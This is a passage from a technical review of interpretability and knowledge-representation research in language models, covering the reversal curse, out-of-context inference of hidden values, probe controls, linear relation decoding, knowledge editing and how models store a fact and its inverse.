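The geometry also carries less information than a set of rules about relations. These graphs have only one kind of link, and a plain dot product is the same in either order, so the geometry can show that two people are closely related but not which one is the father. It doesn't remove the reversal curse either, since the researchers had to state each link in both directions to get good results on large graphs, though this may be unnecessary on small ones.

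Some models instead learned a zigzag, in which neighbours are far apart and nodes two steps apart are close. Adding links from each node to itself usually removed the zigzag. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest this effect could explain why identity sentences such as "Paul, Paul" help with two-hop questions.

### Putting hidden values into words

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a language model could name a hidden value from indirect evidence alone. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on five tasks, and GPT-4 on all but the functions task.

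| Hidden value | Evidence in one training document | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which city an ID stands for | A distance or compass direction between it and another place | Named the city 56% of the time |
| A coin's bias | One coin flip | Often got the direction, but not the size |
| A function | Its output for one input | Defined most of the simple functions |
| A pair of unnamed functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of them | Poor, but above the baseline |
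| Variables equal to 0 or 1 | Whether the sum of several is odd | Put 80% probability on the correct values |

The last task is the most like a puzzle. Suppose that $X_1 + X_2$ is odd, $X_2 + X_3$ is even and $X_1 + X_2 + X_3$ is odd. No single statement gives any of the values, but the three together imply that $X_1$ is 1 and the other two are 0.

For the hidden cities, the researchers used five well-known ones and stated their distances only to cities at least 2,000 km away. They added random errors of up to 200 km so the model couldn't match the numbers to distances it had memorised. Guessing at random among the five cities would average 20%, so 56% is good evidence of inference. GPT-3.5 also picked a common local food 57% of the time, when the four wrong options came from nearby countries. The food question takes two steps, first inferring the hidden city and then linking it to a food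 using knowledge from pretraining.

Using famous cities made the task easier. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5's answer was Istanbul, even when the training text included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The model's prior over cities outweighed this evidence.

The results for functions were also uneven. The models could define $x - 1$ about 65% of the time but showed no ability to define $x + 5$, often answering $x + 2$ or $x + 3$ instead. Familiarity alone doesn't explain this, since in another run they succeeded on $x + 883$. They were also weak at combining two functions learned separately, scoring only 6% above the baseline.

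A model trained on flips of a biased coin can be sensitive to the bias without stating it accurately. Telling a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the model has to combine many documents. When asked which of the two biases the coin had, every model favoured 0.8. But the models trained on a bias of 0.8 favoured it more strongly, and researchers could use this difference to correctly identify the training bias of 22 out of 24 GPT-3.5 models. The models also exaggerated the bias when predicting flips, and the researchers don't know why. For a coin with a bias of 0.8, they gave the more likely side a probability of more than 90%.

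Treutlein and colleagues think it unlikely that the fine-tuned model recalled training documents when asked a question and worked out the answer then, because GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. With the documents in its prompt, it essentially failed the city, coin and variable tasks. They didn't allow written reasoning in this test, so it only shows what the model can infer immediately from the prompt.

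GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were given, and Llama 3 gave similar results on the variables. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites a related finding by Betley and colleagues (2025) that models trained on risky choices could sometimes describe themselves as risky. These results establish that the ability exists, but none comes from a current frontier model, so the scores may be out of date.

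### Inferring which description fits

*Out-of-Context Abduction* reports a related test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Abduction means inferring the best explanation for observations. Imran and colleagues trained the models on descriptions of three invented chatbots but on no examples of their behaviour. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross answers yes-or-no questions incorrectly, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then put a few replies in one chatbot's style into the conversation and asked the model for that chatbot's name.

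After seeing one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had seen none. It couldn't identify the other two chatbots, and examples of Axolotl's style made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three. A single German reply is enough to point to Pangolin, so GPT-4o's success is only weak evidence that it can combine many clues.

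A second experiment comes closer to that. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies in which more and more words began with vowels. A model already trained on the chatbot descriptions was beginning half its words with vowels after four rounds, while a model without that training needed seven. The first model also became more likely to call itself Axolotl, but only until the second round. By the sixth, it was less likely to do so than at the start, even though its replies fitted the description better. The descriptions helped it learn the behaviour, but the evidence that it had inferred which chatbot it was imitating is weak. It may have forgotten the name during further training.

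### Why these inferences succeed where inverses and second hops fail

In the comparison task, every comparison involving Ada trains the model's representation of Ada, and the model starts from that same representation when asked her age. But "Ruth's husband is Paul" changes what the model stores about Ruth, while the question of who Paul's wife is starts from Paul. Similarly, if the model sees a fact only in isolation, it stores that fact where the second step of a two-step question can't reach it.

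Training also favours learning a hidden value more strongly. If the model represents Ada's age as 11, its predictions improve for all 54 comparisons involving it. Learning who Paul's wife is would improve none of its predictions on a text that gives only husbands. In the version with missing ages, a model could memorise 563,000 facts, or it could store 20,000 values and compare them, using about one twenty-eighth as much storage.

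Shared hidden values also help. With 1,000 entities and 20 values, about 50 entities have each value. The model has learned from people with stated ages how an 11-year-old compares with others, so it only has to give Ada a representation similar to those of other 11-year-olds. This resembles Hinton's example of Jane and the shared attributes in Huang and colleagues' experiments, whereas a married couple shares its answer with nobody else.

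The difference may therefore depend more on how densely the facts are connected than on the type of inference. This would fit the contrast between Kim and colleagues' kinship models and the models trained on isolated celebrities. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that associative memory adequately accounts for unconnected facts, but that geometry matters when facts depend on one another. These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of density.

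If the limits on using a value depend on where the model stores it, an inferred value should have the same limits as a stated one. An ordinary transformer that learned Ada's age from comparisons could use it to compare her age with someone else's. But if Ada is Ben's boss, the model should still fail when asked the age of Ben's boss, unless training also gave it practice using Ada's age as a second hop.

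## What a probe must show to count as finding a rule

To recover the rules of a database from a model, a researcher has to distinguish between two models that give the same answers. Suppose that two models both answer "1951" to the question of when Ruth's husband was born. The first has a table with an entry $a(x)$ for every wife $x$ in the database. The second stores only the premises $p(x)$, which say who each husband is and when he was born, and applies an operation $f$ to them. For everyone in the database,

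$$a(x) = f(p(x)),$$

so no question about these people can separate the models. This holds even if the training text never states the answer. The first model may have filled in its table during training, as the models that link Ruth directly to Karl seem to do. In that case an inference did take place, but only its result is left.

The two models give different answers when a premise changes. If we change the second model's stored birth year for Paul to 1949, it will answer 1949, while the first will still answer 1951. To answer for a new couple, the first model needs another entry in its table, while the second needs only the two premises. An ordinary probe doesn't change premises or add couples, so it can't make this comparison by itself.

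### How a probe can mislead

A probe trained to read a wife's name from her husband's state could memorize the pairs, such as Paul and Ruth, because each man's state is different. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorize in this way. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probes to predict those labels. A probe's selectivity is its score on parts of speech minus its score on the random labels.

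| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer barely improves accuracy on the real task but makes the probe much better at memorising. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks most informative. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity than the first (31.4 versus 26.0).

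In the family database, testing the probe on new couples prevents it from using a memorised list, but it could still use surnames. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a similar shortcut. Its probes predict whether inserting a given state will lead a model to the right answer, which happens more often with states from early positions. The paper also trains a control probe on labels shuffled among the states at each position. This probe can still learn which positions succeed more often, but nothing about individual states, so if the real probe does better, it must be reading more than position. The equivalent here would be to shuffle the wives within each family, which keeps the surnames informative but breaks up the couples.

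Random labels are also an imperfect control. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74% on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other evidence suggested otherwise.

A more serious problem for finding rules is that the probe can make the inference itself. Suppose that Karl's state has a part that encodes his father, and Ruth's has a part that encodes her husband. Both parts contain the same vector for Paul. A probe that receives both states can multiply these parts together:

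$$\text{father}(\text{Karl}) \cdot \text{husband}(\text{Ruth}) = \text{Paul} \cdot \text{Paul} = 1.$$

If the vectors for different men are nearly at right angles, the product for Karl and any other woman is close to 0. The probe therefore identifies Karl's mother, and it will also identify mothers in families outside its training data. But the model in this example has no facts about mothers and no rule that a father's wife is a mother, so the probe learned the rule from its own training labels.

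A random-label control would not catch the problem in this hypothetical example, because the probe would do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats this pattern, called high selectivity, as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That conclusion is too strong when the property follows from others that the model stores.

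Finally, a probe can read information the model doesn't use, as with the bridge entity, which is readable long before it affects the answer.

### Separating the model's inference from the probe's

One safeguard is to fit the probe on stated facts and score it only on implied ones. For example, everyone in Paris might speak French in a database, while the text gives the language of only some residents. The researcher fits a probe on those residents and tests it on the others, so the score can't come from facts the model memorised from the text. Kim and colleagues scored their probe on families whose facts were all stated, so their scores lack this safeguard.

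A probe could read "Paris" from the model's internal state for a resident and supply "French" itself. To test for this, a researcher can train a second model on the same people and cities, but with languages assigned at random, and then fit a probe to each model using the languages that the original rule would give. In the second model, the probe can predict the languages of new people only by reading their cities and applying the rule itself. If the probe does equally well on both models, its success is no evidence that the first model encodes the implied languages. A higher score on the first model would suggest that it does, though that model could have worked out the languages during training and stored them one by one.

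The test also needs relations outside the rule's scope, because a model may apply symmetry to every relation. If a probe for marriage also accepts the pair Lena and her boss, it has found something broader than marriage. None of the studies described here combines these controls in a search for a rule.

### Linear probes of untrained networks

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a probe can succeed even on an untrained network. In the paper's simulation, a network receives a complicated encoding of a point on a square, and a linear probe tries to recover the point's two coordinates. With about 100 features, the probe does about as well on a network with random weights as on a trained one. A wide random layer computes so many functions of its input that a weighted sum of them can approximate almost any smooth function.

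They therefore also run the prediction in reverse, from the coordinates $z$ to the network's features $f$:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|f - Wz - \mu|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,|f - \mathbb{E}f|^2}.$$

Here $W$ and $\mu$ give the best linear fit. The score is high only if the coordinates account for most of the variation in the features. With 1,024 features, the score was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for a trained one and 0.99 for one trained with weight decay. The ordinary probe was almost perfect on all three.

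Two further tests are whether the features' main directions of variation follow the coordinates and whether a probe still works under new conditions. Kutluozen and colleagues applied all three tests to pretrained image models. For DINOv3, the ordinary probe explained 88% of the variation in the positions of people and animals in drawings, but the positions explained only 18% of the variation in the model's features, compared with 2% for random weights. When they applied the probe to a different drawing style, the correlation between its predictions and the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. They conclude that pretraining adds real structure, but that the positions are far from dominant in the features.

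These tests can't show that a model doesn't use a property, since a direction with little variation may still affect its output. Kutluozen and colleagues also haven't tried them on language models. The problem is probably smaller for stated facts about invented people. An image contains the positions of its figures, so even a network with random weights can pass them on, but nothing in the name "Ruth" indicates whom she married.

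A probe for an implied fact is more likely to succeed even when the model hasn't learned that fact. If a model's hidden state encodes both Ada's and Ben's ages, who is older can be computed from them, and even random layers above that state could make the answer readable to the probe. A suitable control would reset those upper layers to random weights, keep the lower layers unchanged and refit the probe. If the probe's score stayed the same, it would be evidence only that the model encodes the two ages, not that it learned to compare them.

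A linear probe can also fail to find information that the model does encode. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer with a non-linear output layer on division in modular arithmetic. In one run the model was about 95% accurate, but a linear probe of the same states was about 20% accurate. They argue that anything a transformer reads out through a linear layer must occupy a fixed linear subspace, which would explain why linear probes usually work. But a model with a linear output layer has to produce "1951" in a form that this layer can read, whether the answer came from a table or a rule.

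### Relations that one matrix can fit

Some probes aim to capture a whole relation in one formula. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximate the step from subject to object by

$$o \approx \beta W_r\, s + b_r,$$

where $s$ is the state at the subject's name in an intermediate layer and $o$ is the final state that yields the object. The matrix $W_r$ and the shift $b_r$ are the same for every subject, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. They don't train the matrix on labels. They calculate it from how the model's own output responds to small changes in $s$, averaged over eight examples, which leaves little room for memorising.

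They then check whether the formula predicts the same first token as the model for other subjects. With GPT-J, the predictions matched more than 60% of the time for almost half of the 47 relations. They also invert the formula to calculate a change in $s$ that should make the model give a different object. If this change makes the model answer that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet, the formula describes something the model uses. For some relations, such as a company and its CEO, the formula often disagreed with the model even on facts the model knew.

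In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found that a probe can fit well even when there is no rule to find. They trained a one-layer transformer on 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations, each of which paired subjects and attributes at random. Given enough width, one matrix per relation could read the attributes almost perfectly, even for subjects not used to fit the matrix.

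This works because the model stores each subject's attributes in the subject's own embedding. In a simplified version with two relations,

$$s_{\text{Ruth}} = \begin{pmatrix} \text{Paul} \\ \text{Oslo} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{husband}} = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix picks out the upper half of any woman's embedding, which contains her husband. It would fit just as well if the couples had been paired at random. A random one-to-one pairing of 4,096 subjects takes about 43,000 bits to specify, but the matrix doesn't need to contain any of them because they are already in the embeddings. A relation that one matrix fits can therefore be a compact, well-organised store of instances.

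Ravfogel and colleagues froze the trained network, drew new random pairings and gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded those pairings. The network answered many questions about the new facts without further training. So it had learned to select, for any subject, the part of the embedding that belongs to the relation in the question. But this operation only retrieves facts and doesn't infer them, so an operation can generalise to new facts without being one of the database's rules.

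How well a matrix fits may also depend more on the subjects than on the relation. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that the formula matched OLMo-3-7B's answers 87.5% of the time for countries and their capitals, but 7.5% for people and their fathers. They could predict much of this variation without using the relation. For each subject, they estimated which words the model was most likely to produce after a prompt of the form "Norway is known for". The higher the model's answer for the relation ranked among those words, the better the formula tended to fit, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. A poor fit for fathers may therefore mean that fathers aren't prominent in the model's internal states for people, and it is weak evidence about whether the model has rules of kinship.

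In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's matrix to the subjects of other relations. The matrix for the gender associated with an occupation worked about as well for personal characteristics and university degrees. They conclude that the matrices extract broad properties, such as gender or country, and don't represent specific relations.

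They also trained a small network to produce matrices for relations it hadn't seen. Outside arithmetic, it succeeded only when a new relation was nearly interchangeable with a known one. For new operations of the form "plus X" or "minus X", its matrices gave the right answer 96% of the time on average. This is closer to a rule, because the matrices must change in a regular way with the number. But the network was trained on the correct answers, so it may have learned some of the arithmetic itself.

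The rules of the family database connect several relations, but a matrix for one relation doesn't capture those connections. Comparing matrices would give only limited evidence that the model had found a rule. If the matrices for "father", "wife" and "mother" all fit their stated facts, then applying "father" and then "wife" must lead from Karl to Ruth, just as "mother" does, even if the model never performed the two steps in sequence.

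### Changing a premise

Patching and similar interventions test whether the model uses what a probe reads. Ravfogel and colleagues used their matrices to change one attribute of a subject at a time. The model's answer for that relation changed to match, and its answers for other relations mostly stayed the same. That is the right result for random facts, but in a database with rules, changing a premise should also change the facts that follow from it.

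The intervention has to be narrow, because replacing the model's whole state for Ruth with its state for Nora could also copy over a memorised answer about when Nora's husband was born. Ye and colleagues avoided this by inserting a bridge entity's state while the model processed an unrelated question.

Another approach is to edit the premise in the model's weights. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, developed a benchmark of 5,000 edits to test whether editing methods also update the facts that depend on an edited one. Some questions test logical consequences, such as those that follow from siblinghood being symmetric, and some are two-hop questions in which the edited fact is the first or second step. Others check that the edit doesn't change facts it shouldn't.

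Cohen and colleagues built the benchmark to judge editing methods, but it can also help distinguish a table from a rule. Suppose an edit changes Paul's birth year from 1951 to 1949.

| Question | Before the edit | After, if the model stores the conclusion | After, if it computes the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Paul born? | 1951 | 1949 | 1949 |
| When was Ruth's husband born? | 1951 | 1951 | 1949 |
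| When was Nora born? | 1953 | 1953 | 1953 |

The last row guards against an edit that simply makes the model say "1949" more often.

Cohen and colleagues found that three popular editing methods usually changed the target fact but often failed to change its consequences. Larger models did better, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked best. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the failures don't show that they stored every conclusion separately. Wang and colleagues' two-hop model, for example, keeps a second copy of many facts in its upper layers. An edit that reached only the lower copy would change the answer about Paul but not the answer about Ruth's husband, even though the model computes that second answer rather than storing it. A conclusion that changes correctly after an edit is therefore more informative than one that stays the same.

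An edit can also damage the representations that inference depends on. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a small transformer on 2,048 entities arranged in three random rings, with relations such as "two places clockwise". The model's internal states came to mirror the rings. Editing a single fact distorted this structure and made the model worse at both recall and inference. The distortion was greater when the edit moved an entity further round the ring.

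It also isn't always clear what should follow from an edit. If Ruth's husband becomes Emil, the database doesn't determine whether Nora is still married to Emil or who Karl's father is. Even changing Paul's birth year to 1949 means the facts no longer determine Ruth's age, because she is younger than Paul and older than Nora and could have been born in 1950, 1951 or 1952.

### Consequences, operations and rules

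Researchers have often found the consequences of a rule in a model. Wang and colleagues' model could give most of the values missing from its training text, and Hinton's network had units that represented generations, though no fact in its training data mentioned them. Researchers can observe both results without knowing how the models produced them.

Finding the operation means identifying the computation that leads from the premises to the conclusion, and showing that it works with other premises. The two-hop circuit nearly meets this standard for facts that appeared in training chains, especially when combined with Ye and colleagues' insertion test. Feng and colleagues' grafting experiment is also good evidence, since a weight change learned with one set of facts let another model draw conclusions from different facts.

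A representation of the rule itself would be a part of the model that encodes the rule for all families. Removing it should stop the model from inferring that a father's wife is a mother, but leave intact the stated facts it learned about fathers, wives and mothers. A researcher could also train many models on databases with and without the rule, and test whether a probe of this part can predict which kind of database a new model was trained on. None of the experiments described so far attempts this. The models in *Connecting the Dots* could describe some hidden functions in words, but nobody located what inside the models produced those descriptions.

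A model may follow a rule without having any internal state that represents it. A pocket calculator gives the same result for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, although none of its components represents the law that the order of addition doesn't matter. Similarly, a model could have an operation that correctly infers the mother in every family, but no state from which a probe could read the rule. A researcher would then have to work out the rule by studying the operation.

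## Whether a fact and its inverse are stored once or twice

A model may store the marriage of Ruth and Paul once, in a record that works in both directions, or twice, in one record leading from Ruth to Paul and another from Paul to Ruth. Either way, it can output that Paul is Ruth's husband and that Ruth is Paul's wife. The difference matters when looking for rules inside a model. A single record makes the link between husbands and wives part of how the model stores marriages, but two records need not be connected in the trained model, and someone could change one without affecting the other.

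Kim and colleagues found a structure in which one matrix covers both directions of a relation. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that models store each direction separately, even when they answer reversed questions perfectly.

### Weight decay and the missing parents

Kim and colleagues trained 27 copies of a 206-million-parameter model on their 1,000 families, half of which lacked all facts about fathers and mothers. They tried nine strengths of weight decay, from 0 to 6, with three random seeds for each. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but every model with weight decay below 1.0 failed on the withheld parents. At higher settings, some models reached near-perfect accuracy on them and others still failed.

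At the peak learning rate in this experiment, a weight decay of 1.0 removes 0.03% of every weight at each training step. A weight that receives no other updates therefore halves in about 2,300 steps, compared with about 23,000 at a weight decay of 0.1. As in the two-hop experiments, such strong weight decay presumably favours a solution that stores less. In a complete family, the 12 facts about parents follow from the other 24, so a model that derives them has a third fewer facts to store. It can derive the parents in the incomplete families in the same way.

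The group concludes that the reversal curse results from training that constrains the model too little, rather than from an inherent limitation. The successful models show that next-token training can recover inverse facts. But strong weight decay didn't guarantee success, and three seeds per setting are too few to tell how often it works.

The layout of the text may also have helped. All of a family's facts are in one document, in random order, so a parent's name often comes after a child's. The model is therefore trained to predict parents' names with the child already in its context, which doesn't happen when the text always puts the parent first. In the complete families, the fact that Debra's son is Henry often appears before the model has to predict Henry's mother, so it can learn the inference with the premise in its context. All 27 models were trained on text with this layout, so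 the layout can't explain why only some succeeded. Still, the result may not carry over to facts scattered across separate documents.

### One matrix for both directions

The group compared models that recovered the missing parents with models that didn't, to see how the successful ones represent kinship. The failed model they studied closely scored below 40% on the withheld facts, where guessing would score 33%, and the successful one scored over 98%.

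The bilinear probe from the first section scores each pair of people with a fitted matrix $M_r$, aiming for 1 for true pairs and 0 for all others:

$$f_r(s, o) = s^{\top} M_r\, o = \sum_{i,j} s_i\,(M_r)_{ij}\,o_j.$$

Each entry of $M_r$ weights the product of one number in the subject's state $s$ and one number in the object's state $o$.

In a toy version, each state has only two numbers. Let Ruth be $(1, 0)$ and Paul $(0, 1)$. This matrix then represents "husband":

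$$M_{\text{husband}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With Ruth as subject and Paul as object, the score is 1. With the two exchanged, it is 0, so unlike a plain dot product the score can tell a husband from a wife. Transposing the matrix, which swaps its rows and columns, gives the inverse relation:

$$M_{\text{husband}}^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = M_{\text{wife}}.$$

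Now Paul as subject and Ruth as object score 1. This works for any matrix and any two states, because a single number equals its own transpose:

$$s^{\top} M o = (s^{\top} M o)^{\top} = o^{\top} M^{\top} s.$$

Multiplying two matrices chains their relations. For the wife of someone's husband, the product is

$$M_{\text{husband}}\, M_{\text{wife}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

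which scores 1 for Ruth paired with herself, as it should. With more numbers per state, there is room for Karl. If everyone's state has length 1 and different people's states are at right angles, then $M_{\text{mother}} = \text{Karl}\,\text{Ruth}^{\top}$ and $M_{\text{husband}} = \text{Ruth}\,\text{Paul}^{\top}$, and

$$M_{\text{mother}}\, M_{\text{husband}} = \text{Karl}\,(\text{Ruth}^{\top}\text{Ruth})\,\text{Paul}^{\top} = \text{Karl}\,\text{Paul}^{\top}.$$

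This is the matrix for "father". (The first step goes on the left here; Kim and colleagues write the factors in the opposite order.)

In the successful model, the bilinear probe's accuracy rose sharply in layers 6 to 9 and peaked above 95% on new families, where chance is one third. Transposed matrices and products also scored well in these layers. In the failed model, all three scores were low throughout.

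Adding a fixed vector to the subject's state gave the object's state only for husbands and wives. This can't work for other relations. For example, Karl is the son of both Ruth and Paul, so adding the same "son" vector to either parent's state would have to give Karl's state, which is possible only if Ruth and Paul have the same state. Some of the failed models had a linear map from subject to object for certain relations, but not consistently.

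### How much the probe establishes

The transpose test adds little to the husband test. Since the identity above holds for any matrix, a probe that recognises husbands will also recognise wives once someone transposes its matrix, whatever the model has learned. Even a model that has only the forward fact could pass. Suppose that Ruth's state contains her own identity and her husband's, while Paul's contains only his own:

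$$s_{\text{Ruth}} = \begin{pmatrix} \text{Ruth} \\ \text{Paul} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s_{\text{Paul}} = \begin{pmatrix} \text{Paul} \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{husband}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The score for this pair is $\text{Paul} \cdot \text{Paul} = 1$, and the transposed matrix gives the same score for Paul and his wife. The probe can compute this score because it receives both states. But a question about Paul's wife supplies only Paul's state, which contains no information about Ruth, so the model couldn't name her.

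The product test is harder to pass, because it fails if different people's states overlap too much. But passing it still doesn't show that the model ever takes the two steps.

Comparing the two models gives better evidence. Both had learned every fact about the families used for the probe, but kinship in new families could be read in this form from only one of them. The two models therefore organise the same facts differently.

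That difference concerns stated facts, though, because the group used only complete families for the probes. The appendices contain no probe test on the 500 incomplete families. So it remains unknown whether the successful model represents a mother it had to infer in the same way as one the text named. Applying the existing "mother" matrix to the incomplete families would be an easy first check. A high score wouldn't prove that the model represents both the same way, because the probe itself could derive the mother from the stated children and spouses.

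### Edits that spread

The editing experiment tests more directly whether a fact and its inverse are stored once or twice. Kim and colleagues took 50 marriages from the complete families and gave each woman a new husband with the same family name. They fine-tuned one layer at a time on the single new fact, then asked the model about facts that should change with it: the new husband's wife, the children's father and the new husband's children.

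Nearly all the edits changed the targeted fact in both the successful and the failed models. They also changed many of the dependent facts in the successful models, but almost none in the failed ones. This is hard to explain if the successful models had stored each direction separately. The training text had stated both directions for these families, so an edit that trained only the forward fact should have left a separately stored inverse unchanged.

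Across models, the peak accuracy of the bilinear probe and the best spread of an edit were closely related, with a straight line accounting for 94% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.939$). But the models tended either to solve the task or to fail it, and two clusters of points can produce a high $R^2$ whatever separates them. Strong weight decay, for instance, might produce both the bilinear structure and the spreading edits without one depending on the other.

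Edits spread best when made in layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the probe works best. The group suggests that an edit has to change a person's representation while it is still forming. It also suggests that attention carries out the bilinear comparison, since attention multiplies the states of pairs of tokens. Attention can't be the whole explanation, because a question about the new husband's wife doesn't contain her name, so attention has no state for her to compare with his.

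According to the appendix, the new husband in the edits was another female member of the same family. If this isn't a mistake, many edits contradicted other facts in the training text, and it is less clear what they should have implied.

### Training with blanks

Coda-Forno and colleagues give their models far more worked examples. Their main dataset has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse, which makes 40,000 possible three-token sequences. They withheld the reversed sequence for 200 facts and trained on the other 39,800 sequences, which include both directions of 19,800 facts. Models trained from scratch on next-token prediction still scored near 0% on the withheld inverses.

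They compared this with two methods that hide words, masked training and a version of next-token prediction that first shows the model a copy of the sentence with blanks. In the second method, the model might read "blank, husband, Paul" and then have to produce "Ruth, husband, Paul", with only the second copy counting towards the loss. The last column of the table gives the accuracy when training never hid the source, which is the subject of the forward fact (here, Ruth).

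| Dataset | Masked training | Next-token with a blanked copy | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last two rows aren't a fair comparison of the methods, because masked training used BERT-Large (340 million parameters) and the other method used Gemma-3 (4 billion).

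Hiding Ruth lets the model practice recalling her from Paul, so the worked examples only have to teach it that "Paul, wife, blank" is another way to ask for her name. Without that practice, the model scored 0%, even with the same text.

It isn't clear whether the ablation's ban on hiding the source also applied to the reversed sentences of the other 19,800 facts. If it did, the models never practised answering any reversed question, so a score of 0% would be expected. A cleaner ablation would ban hiding the source only in the 200 test facts. Ordinary next-token training comes close to this, because it trains the model to end the reversed worked examples with the source. Its failure suggests that practice on other facts isn't enough.

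Predicting the source was not always sufficient either. On the three-token facts, the method with a blanked copy had some success whenever training sometimes hid the source, but masked training succeeded reliably only when it hid both the source and the target. In another test, the researchers hid the source and the relation but never the target, and the model scored 0% on an ordinary forward question. The target had been visible in every training sentence, so a model can use a name as a clue thousands of times without learning to produce it.

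The one-layer theory of Jeon and colleagues gives a reason to expect this. Hiding Ruth strengthens the link from Paul to Ruth, but the link from Ruth to Paul is a different entry in the table, so a model that can answer both questions has learned two links. Forward and inverse facts also occupy different blocks of the same weight matrix in the one-layer model of Ma and colleagues. When training includes the identity sentences, gradient descent fills the inverse block as well. So a model that stores a fact twice may still have inferred the second copy.

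When the researchers asked the equivalent of who Paul's husband is, the models never answered "Ruth", so the two entries are more than a loose association between names. Kassner and colleagues' BERT had reversed every relation, but its training text contained no separate word for the inverse.

### Distances and difference vectors

Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for signs of a single record inside the models. They took states from the feed-forward block of each layer, the part that processes each position separately and that researchers often compare to a lookup table. They used the state at the position where the model has to answer, for both the forward question (Ruth's husband) and the reversed one (Paul's wife), and measured the cosine distance between the two:

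$$1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}.$$

The distance between two states is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The forward and reversed states were far apart on average across 20 facts. In the masked model, they were about as different as states from unrelated facts.

A single entry could also produce this result, which the researchers take as a sign of separate entries. In the toy example above, the matrix $M_{\text{husband}}$ gives both answers. Starting from Ruth, $\text{Ruth}^{\top} M_{\text{husband}}$ gives $(0, 1)$, which is Paul, and starting from Paul, $M_{\text{husband}}\,\text{Paul}$ gives $(1, 0)$, which is Ruth. These vectors are at right angles, so their distance is 1, even though both come from the same matrix entry. States that must produce different names should differ, especially in the later layers.

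In the second test, the researchers checked whether the states for the forward and reversed questions differ in a regular way, which is possible even if they are far apart. They subtracted the reversed state from the forward one and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the resulting vectors from differences between the forward state and the state for some other fact. If one fixed operation reversed every fact, the true pairs might have a recognisable difference.

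The classifier could not distinguish true reversals from unrelated facts in the model trained with blanked copies. In the masked model, it mainly confused true reversals with other facts about the same source. The researchers conclude that masked training organises facts more strongly around the entity, but this is inconsistent with their distance measurements, in which facts with the same source were closer together in the model trained with blanked copies.

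This classifier can also miss a bilinear relation. Suppose that each state is a single number, either 1 or −1, and that the two states of a true pair always have the same sign. Their product identifies the pairs perfectly:

| States | True pair | Product | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| −1 and −1 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and −1 | no | −1 | 2 |
| −1 and 1 | no | −1 | −2 |

A linear classifier on the differences uses a single cut-off, and no cut-off puts 0 on one side and both 2 and −2 on the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only linear structure. Their source-prediction results are therefore better evidence that a fact and its inverse are stored as two entries than their measurements of the models' states are.

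### One person in two roles

A model trained on "Ruth's husband is Paul" represents Ruth as an input in its lower layers and Paul as an output in its upper ones. To name Paul's wife, it has to represent Paul as an input. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose that transformers fail at this reversal because they don't connect the two representations of Paul. In cognitive science, the binding problem is how a brain or network joins information from different places into one object.

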